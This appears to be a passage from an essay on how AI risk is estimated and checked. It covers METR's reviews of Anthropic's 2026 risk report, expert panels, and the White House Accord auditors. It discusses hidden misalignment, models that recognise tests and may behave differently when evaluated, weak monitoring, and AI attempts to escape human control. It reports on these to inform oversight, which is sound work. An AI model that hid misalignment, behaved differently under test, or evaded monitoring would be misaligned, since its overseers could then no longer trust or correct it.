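SaferAI calls its Cybench study a preliminary demonstration. It proposes using more experts, longer discussions and extra rounds, and extending the method to other steps of a cyberattack. It intends the estimates as indicative probabilities for future models, given their Cybench scores. But once models can solve every task on a benchmark, further progress no longer changes the estimate. METR had a similar problem when its suite ran short of hard tasks and its time horizons became unreliable.

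The estimates cover only attacks in which a person chooses the target and the model helps. They leave out attacks that a model starts on its own initiative, which is a larger omission for anyone worried about losing control of AI. A model's score on hacking problems doesn't show whether it would start such an attack.

### Panels that describe disagreement in words

Governments also get advice from large scientific panels, which have to produce a text that people with very different opinions can accept. The best known is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The report describes the range of expert opinion on how likely people are to lose control of AI, but doesn't pool it into a probability. According to the first edition, some experts found this scenario implausible,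 some found it likely, and others thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The General Assembly asked it for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it, so the panel can describe a disagreement without ruling on it.

Such wording is accurate but hard to use. A minister who reads that some experts find a scenario implausible can't tell whether "some" means three people or half the field, or whether "implausible" means 5% or 0.001%. Nor can anyone later check the sentence against what happens. The panels can fairly reply that a single number would depend heavily on whom they had invited and how they averaged the answers. They could still publish members' individual forecasts next to the text, along with the evidence that would change those forecasts.

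### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The experts in these studies worked from public evidence. But much of the best evidence on whether an AI company's own models might act against it is inside the company.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. The company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons, but *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide, describes the misalignment case as the most formal of the three.

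That case, set out in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The third is that they are very unlikely to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Others concern the harm from milder kinds of misalignment and the chance that monitoring and other safeguards would prevent it.

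Anthropic gives four arguments for the third claim: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models, and tests of how they behave. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they could support "very unlikely", but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. They might, because Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both the new behaviour tests and the good record of the earlier models.

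The outside review came in October from three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

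The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance a model is secretly misaligned and a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.1%. If a later model has a 30% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if misaligned, and Anthropic has learned nothing new about alignment, the risk is 3%. Reassurance based on weak capabilities lasts only until the models improve, and they have been improving quickly.

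Sceptics could accurately say that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was low, and people concerned about AI risk could accurately say that it found the evidence inadequate. A Community Note that cited only one of these findings might well be rated helpful, but it would leave out the one the other side cares about.

### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Jurkovic and colleagues had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

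No crowd or panel working from the public version could have found this out. Members asked to judge the monitoring would all have been too optimistic for the same reason, and neither bridging ranking nor averaging corrects a shared error. Opponents who designed a test together would have had the same problem unless Anthropic had given them access. A panel could still give a sensible probability based on what it knew, but it couldn't settle whether Anthropic's claim was right.

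The October review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR says it changed some wording and a point of method during Anthropic's check, but none of its conclusions.

An earlier review shows that a sceptical outsider can find flaws in the evidence for a conclusion even when they accept it. In May METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February case that the risk from its models automating research was very low. The case relied partly on a survey about how the models were being used. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone.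 It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

METR's November review of the same topic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was less reassuring. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had changed the definition since its previous report. Even people with full access to the evidence can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold if its wording is open to argument.

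In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's main conclusion but criticised the case for it. Those judgements may be correct, but a slightly lenient reviewer would also have reached them.

Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders depend less on such judgments. Other scientists would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their interpretation. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, and make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

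Within six weeks, the proposal ran into a problem with the redactions to METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Anthropic said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race to build powerful AI, though the same secrecy protects Anthropic's lead. METR published a table listing the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's judgment.

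### What the Accord's auditors could add

On 29 September 2026 six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The Accord calls for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), federal legislation could follow.

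The White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

Auditors could be most useful on questions of measurement. They could check that a company ran the tests it reports, counted the survey answers correctly, and monitored as much of its models' work as it says. If they used the same methods at every company, outsiders could compare the results, which is difficult when each company writes its own risk report. Both camps would probably accept a competent auditor's findings on these questions.

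Auditors would struggle with a claim such as "the risk of misalignment is low". Cotra thinks companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and says researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting rules. Without similar rules, an AI auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own procedure, and the public might wrongly conclude that the company's models were safe.

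### Who reviews the reviewers

Since 15 October, Anthropic has given six METR staff almost the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and a place to work. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis. That is a real improvement on the terms of the October review, though Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information from METR's November work.

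A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with ties that close to a client would have to step aside.

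METR's published criticisms show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic, but a reviewer that can lose access still has a reason to be careful, even if nobody ever threatens it. Professional auditors hired under the Accord might have fewer friends at the companies, but they would depend on the companies for fees and would probably know less about AI.

Independence from the company also isn't enough to satisfy both camps. Gyges worries that METR is too close to Anthropic. A sceptic about AI catastrophe might instead worry that people who choose to work on catastrophic risk already believe in it, and will interpret ambiguous evidence, like the evidence METR had to interpret in November, to fit that belief.

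One remedy would be to let each camp nominate half of a small review team, as the 2023 study did for the panel that would judge its question on AI regulation. The team members would review the private evidence under a confidentiality agreement and publish the forecasts they made before and after seeing it. Readers could then learn whether the evidence had changed the forecasts of people who started far apart, even without seeing it themselves. Under the Accord, the companies hire the auditors, so the companies would have to agree to let a known critic in.
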